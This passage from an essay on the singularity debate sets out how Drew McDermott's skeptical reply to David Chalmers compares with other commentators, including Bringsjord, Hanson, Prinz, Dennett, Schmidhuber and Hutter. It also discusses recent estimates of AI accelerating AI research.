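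Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much extra research labor the acceleration would require. Cotra reasons that progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so doubling the overall pace means finding better algorithms two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labor has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Because the easy ideas also run out sooner, Cotra roughly estimates that doubling the pace would currently take ten times as much labor.

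Needing ten times the labor to double the rate of progress is a case of diminishing returns. Cotra still thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, because better AI also supplies more labor. She thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Diminishing returns to labor are therefore not enough to show that McDermott is right. To find out whether the gains shrink, researchers would have to give successive systems the same computing power and human help, then compare how good a successor each can design.

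## How McDermott's reply compares with the others

McDermott's objections concern what happens after people have built AI, while most of the other skeptics in the symposium doubted that people would build it.

Chalmers sorted the 26 contributions by their attitude to a singularity. About four, by the AI researchers Marcus Hutter, Ray Kurzweil and Jürgen Schmidhuber and the physicist Frank Tipler, wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely. Another eleven or so leaned that way or discussed the idea sympathetically. Three were mildly skeptical, and about seven, including McDermott's, were wholeheartedly skeptical. Chalmers did not classify the remaining contribution, by the philosopher Richard Brown, which was about consciousness.

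Chalmers counts eight AI researchers among the contributors, and all but McDermott and Igor Aleksander fall into the two favorable groups. This is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed in 2012, because the contributors had either accepted an invitation to write about the singularity or offered to.

Chalmers says that only three of the seven wholehearted skeptics, Selmer Bringsjord, McDermott and Arkady Plotnitsky, engage his arguments in detail. The table shows which step each skeptic's main claim would undermine if true.

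| Skeptic | Step in doubt | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Plotnitsky | Reaching AI | Brains and evolution are too complex to reproduce in time |
| Greenfield | Reaching AI | Information processing leaves out understanding |
| Heylighen | Reaching AI | Information processing leaves out the body and its surroundings |
| Nunn | Reaching AI | Information processing leaves out culture |
| Aleksander | Reaching AI; AI+ to AI++ | Designing a designer requires complete self-knowledge |
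| Bringsjord | Reaching AI; reaching AI++ | No ordinary computer can create a system of a higher computational class |
| McDermott | AI to AI+; AI+ to AI++ | No method can be extended without limit, and the gains may shrink |

### Doubts about reaching human level

Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist, attacked both of Chalmers's arguments for the equivalence premise. If the brain is complex enough, people may be unable to emulate it for a very long time. If intelligence evolved only through immense complexity, artificial evolution may be infeasible. According to Awret, Plotnitsky also held that nobody can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely.

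Chalmers replied that his argument allows centuries. He gave the rest of this century to simulating individual brain cells and their connections, another century to any remaining structure that matters, and a third century to the body and its environment. He admitted that these are guesses, but they answer McDermott's point about emulation fairly well. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's behavior only roughly, so it does not need to simulate the physics arbitrarily closely. The point about evolution is harder to answer. Chalmers said that artificial evolution could take a different and simpler route, but nobody knows how simple a successful route could be.

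In *The singularity: Commentary on David Chalmers* (2012), the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield aimed to offer "reality checks". Awret reports that she thought the brain is not computational and that consciousness is crucial for understanding and wisdom. Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics, argued that a brain is inseparable from its surroundings and that an AI confined to a virtual world would be much less capable. The psychiatrist Chris Nunn stressed culture and thought that intelligence is hard to define because information depends on context.

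Chalmers gave all three much the same answer. His argument does not equate intelligence with information processing, so the reasoning still works if a critic substitutes "understanding" for "intelligence". If bodies and culture matter, engineers can put the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings along with its brain.

That is enough to save the equivalence premise, but Chalmers may lose some of the speed he needs for the step from AI+ to AI++. A robot that has to learn from the physical world can't learn a thousand times faster than a person if each experience takes just as long. A simulated world could run faster, but it would need more computing power and would have to be accurate enough for the AI to learn something true from it.

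Aleksander argued that existing AI was still far from human level, and that designing a system more intelligent than people would require complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. The strongest form of this objection is that a designer cannot deliberately improve on an ability without knowing how it works. Chalmers answered that people could emulate a brain first and understand it later by experimenting on the emulation. He added that machine learning and artificial evolution might reach intelligence by routes quite unlike the human one.

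Recent progress in AI favors Chalmers here. The AI models that proved long-open conjectures in 2026 came from machine learning, and their developers had no complete theory of human thought. This progress weakens every objection to the premise that there will be AI. It weakens McDermott's claim about shrinking gains much less. He reportedly allowed that there could be hundreds of AI+ systems, so his objection could be correct even if machines outthink every human.

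### Bringsjord and the limits of computation

Bringsjord, a philosopher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, based his argument on the theory of what computers can compute at all. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and no ordinary computer can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. There are problems that no Turing machine can solve, such as determining, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. A "super-Turing" machine, if one could exist, would solve problems of this sort.

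According to Chalmers, Bringsjord mainly argued that a system at the ordinary level can never create one at the super-Turing level. If so, a line of successors that starts with ordinary AI never reaches AI++, and one of Chalmers's premises must be false. Bringsjord added that humans are already at the super-Turing level, so ordinary AI can't even equal them.

If AI++ had to be super-Turing, this would be a far stronger objection than any about shrinking gains, because extra speed, extra memory and even a million generations of improvement would not help. But Chalmers points out that if humans are at the ordinary Turing level, mice, apes, average people and Einstein all belong to the same computational class. That class covers a huge range of intelligence, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that any human is near the top of it. Chalmers's reply seems decisive against Bringsjord's main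 argument.

Chalmers also thought that ordinary AI might be able to create a super-Turing system. The mathematics rules this out only for a machine limited to its own resources and digital inputs and outputs, whereas a real AI could manipulate physical processes. For example, no program can generate a truly random sequence by computation alone, but an ordinary program could direct a robot to build a Geiger counter and record its clicks. If nature contains super-Turing processes, an AI might assemble a machine that uses them. If human brains use such processes, as Bringsjord supposed, engineers might be able to build them into an AI.

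McDermott's P = NP note concerned a different limit, which is what a computer can do in a reasonable time. Bringsjord's argument doesn't apply to a task like finding 300 mutual friends on Facebook, which a computer could certainly complete given enough time. Time limits are much closer to the problems that engineers face, so McDermott's argument is more relevant. But both arguments fail for a similar reason, since a system can far surpass people without solving every hard problem.

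McDermott also could not have accepted Bringsjord's claim that human minds exceed what computers can do, because he thought the brain is a computer.

Bringsjord was harsher in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011), which found neither rational argument nor observation in favor of the singularity and concluded that its believers are fideists, people who believe on faith. This was unfair to Chalmers, who had published an argument with explicit premises that a critic could reject one by one. Their conclusion is even harder to defend now that METR has measured faster progress at a company whose AI helps with its research.

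### Hanson, Prinz and Dennett

The three mild skeptics questioned the importance of the conclusion more than they disputed the premises. Awret reports that the economist Robin Hanson accepted all three premises. Hanson objected that the conclusion is too weak to be interesting, because ordinary growth will lead to superintelligence anyway. IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, a trend called the Flynn effect, and culture and the economy add to what people can do together.

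Chalmers answered that these trends are too slow. Three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which would raise an average person to about AI+, not AI++. He granted that economic and cultural growth might be more powerful, but said Hanson gave no argument for the enormous acceleration it would need.

Hanson did have grounds for expecting one. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, cites Hanson's earlier work on economic history, in which output doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth therefore sped up roughly 280 times and then 60 times. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But two past jumps are weak evidence for a third, and in the version Hutter cites, superhuman intelligence sets off the next one. Hanson would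 then need something like Chalmers's argument to explain why the jump should happen.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz drew on the simulation argument, in which Nick Bostrom concludes, roughly, that if advanced civilizations run many simulations of people, then we are probably simulated ourselves. Prinz suggested that our superintelligent creators would probably destroy us before we produced an AI++ that could threaten them. Chalmers replied that they might run millions of simulations at once and look only at the statistics afterwards. An unwatched simulation would pose little danger to them, so they would have little reason to end it early.

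Prinz also mentioned disease, environmental destruction and weapons. Any of these could prevent a singularity, but they are all defeaters, and Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters". So Prinz could be right about the future without refuting any premise. McDermott's objections threaten the argument itself, because neither a ceiling on intelligence nor a series of shrinking gains is a defeater.

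*The mystery of David Chalmers* (Dennett, 2012) treated the article as "a mystery story of sorts". According to Chalmers, Dennett took the article's real subject to be consciousness and made only one concrete objection to the argument, that any human measure of intelligence will be so human-centered that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would still capture something people care about. That is true, but Dennett's objection causes more trouble for the proportionality thesis, which needs a scale that still makes sense far above the human level.

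### Schmidhuber and Hutter

The sharpest disagreement among the AI researchers was between McDermott, who saw little reason to think AI++ possible, and Schmidhuber, who thought research was close to achieving it. Schmidhuber's hopes rested on the Gödel machine, his design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change will be useful. In the interview *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he was asked how likely it was that an AI at or below human level would modify itself into a massively superhuman one within hours or days. He answered "High for the next few decades", mostly because his own group's work seemed close to that point.

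Chalmers was wary of Schmidhuber's bold claims about his own designs, and he noted that working Gödel machines lagged far behind the theory. His caution was justified, because the systems that now speed up AI research came from machine learning and do not prove that a change to their successors will help before making it. But Schmidhuber's expectation that AI would contribute to its own improvement within decades has held up better than his choice of method.

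Hutter wrote that he essentially agreed with all of Chalmers's statements, but he gave a more developed reason to expect an upper limit on intelligence than any that Chalmers quotes from McDermott.

Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A formal version of the definition gives every agent a score between 0 and 1 based on its expected performance across all environments, with simpler ones counting more. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but real systems could come closer and closer to it. Similarly, a chess program can approach but not surpass perfect play, which no practical computer could calculate.

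Whether a limit on intelligence rules out an explosion depends partly on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose a program's intelligence I rises towards a maximum of 1. Hutter notes that if researchers measured 1/(1 − I) instead, the score would rise towards infinity. An improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 would then count as a rise from 100 to 1,000.

The same rescaling works on a series like McDermott's. Scores of 115, 117.5 and 118.75 approach a limit of 120. The gap to the limit halves each time, so 1 divided by the gap doubles each time. This turns the converging series into an exponential one without changing the systems. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, which favors McDermott, but adds that among agents close to the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survives or gains power.

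Hutter doubted that humans are close to the maximum possible intelligence but could not rule it out. He predicted a speed explosion but "not necessarily" an intelligence explosion. In the blog post *Hutter on Singularity*, Hanson also read Hutter as unsure whether anything could be much more intelligent than a human, rather than just faster. Since Chalmers defines a singularity as an intelligence explosion, listing Hutter among its wholehearted supporters is a stretch. Hutter's view of the step from AI+ to AI++ was closer to McDermott's than Chalmers's sorting of the replies suggests.

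### Did the commentators neglect the proportionality thesis?

Chalmers called it "a mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis or on the structure of intelligence space (the range of possible intelligent systems and the routes between them).

The complaint is partly unfair to Aleksander. Awret reports that Aleksander thought increases in intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design capacity, which contradicts the thesis. Chalmers's reply discusses only Aleksander's claims about the state of AI and the need for self-knowledge.

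McDermott's remark about ever smaller increases also describes a way the thesis could fail. His view that hardware breakthroughs are discontinuous is a claim about the structure of one design space. Heylighen suggested that a lack of values might slow an explosion until it converged, but Chalmers replied that an AI in a rich environment would not have this problem. Hutter devoted a section of his article to whether intelligence has an upper bound.

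The accounts of McDermott's and Aleksander's commentaries mention the possibility that the gains would shrink, but none includes an estimate of how quickly, or evidence that they would shrink fast enough to prevent superintelligence. Thorstad later made the sustained attack that Chalmers had hoped for, with figures on falling research productivity.

### Whether other dangers matter more

McDermott also thought it a bad idea to spend much time on the singularity, because other topics are more important. According to Chalmers, McDermott was worried about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. Dennett made a similar complaint but was worried about people's dependence on the Internet. In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), Dennett wrote that the idea had the earmarks of an urban legend and listed Chalmers among its "illustrious converts".

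Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if another is more important. If there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, he argued, at least a hundred or so people should be thinking hard about it. That would leave thousands to think about the Internet and millions to think about the environment. He admitted that this thinking might not improve the outcome, but said nobody could judge whether it would without first doing a good deal of it.

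Someone sure that superintelligence is impossible could reject the 1%, but McDermott's objections, as Chalmers and Awret report them, don't justify that much confidence. They show at most that the gains might run out. A critic defending the complaint about priorities would have to show that the hundredth person studying the singularity would do more good by joining the millions already working on the environment.
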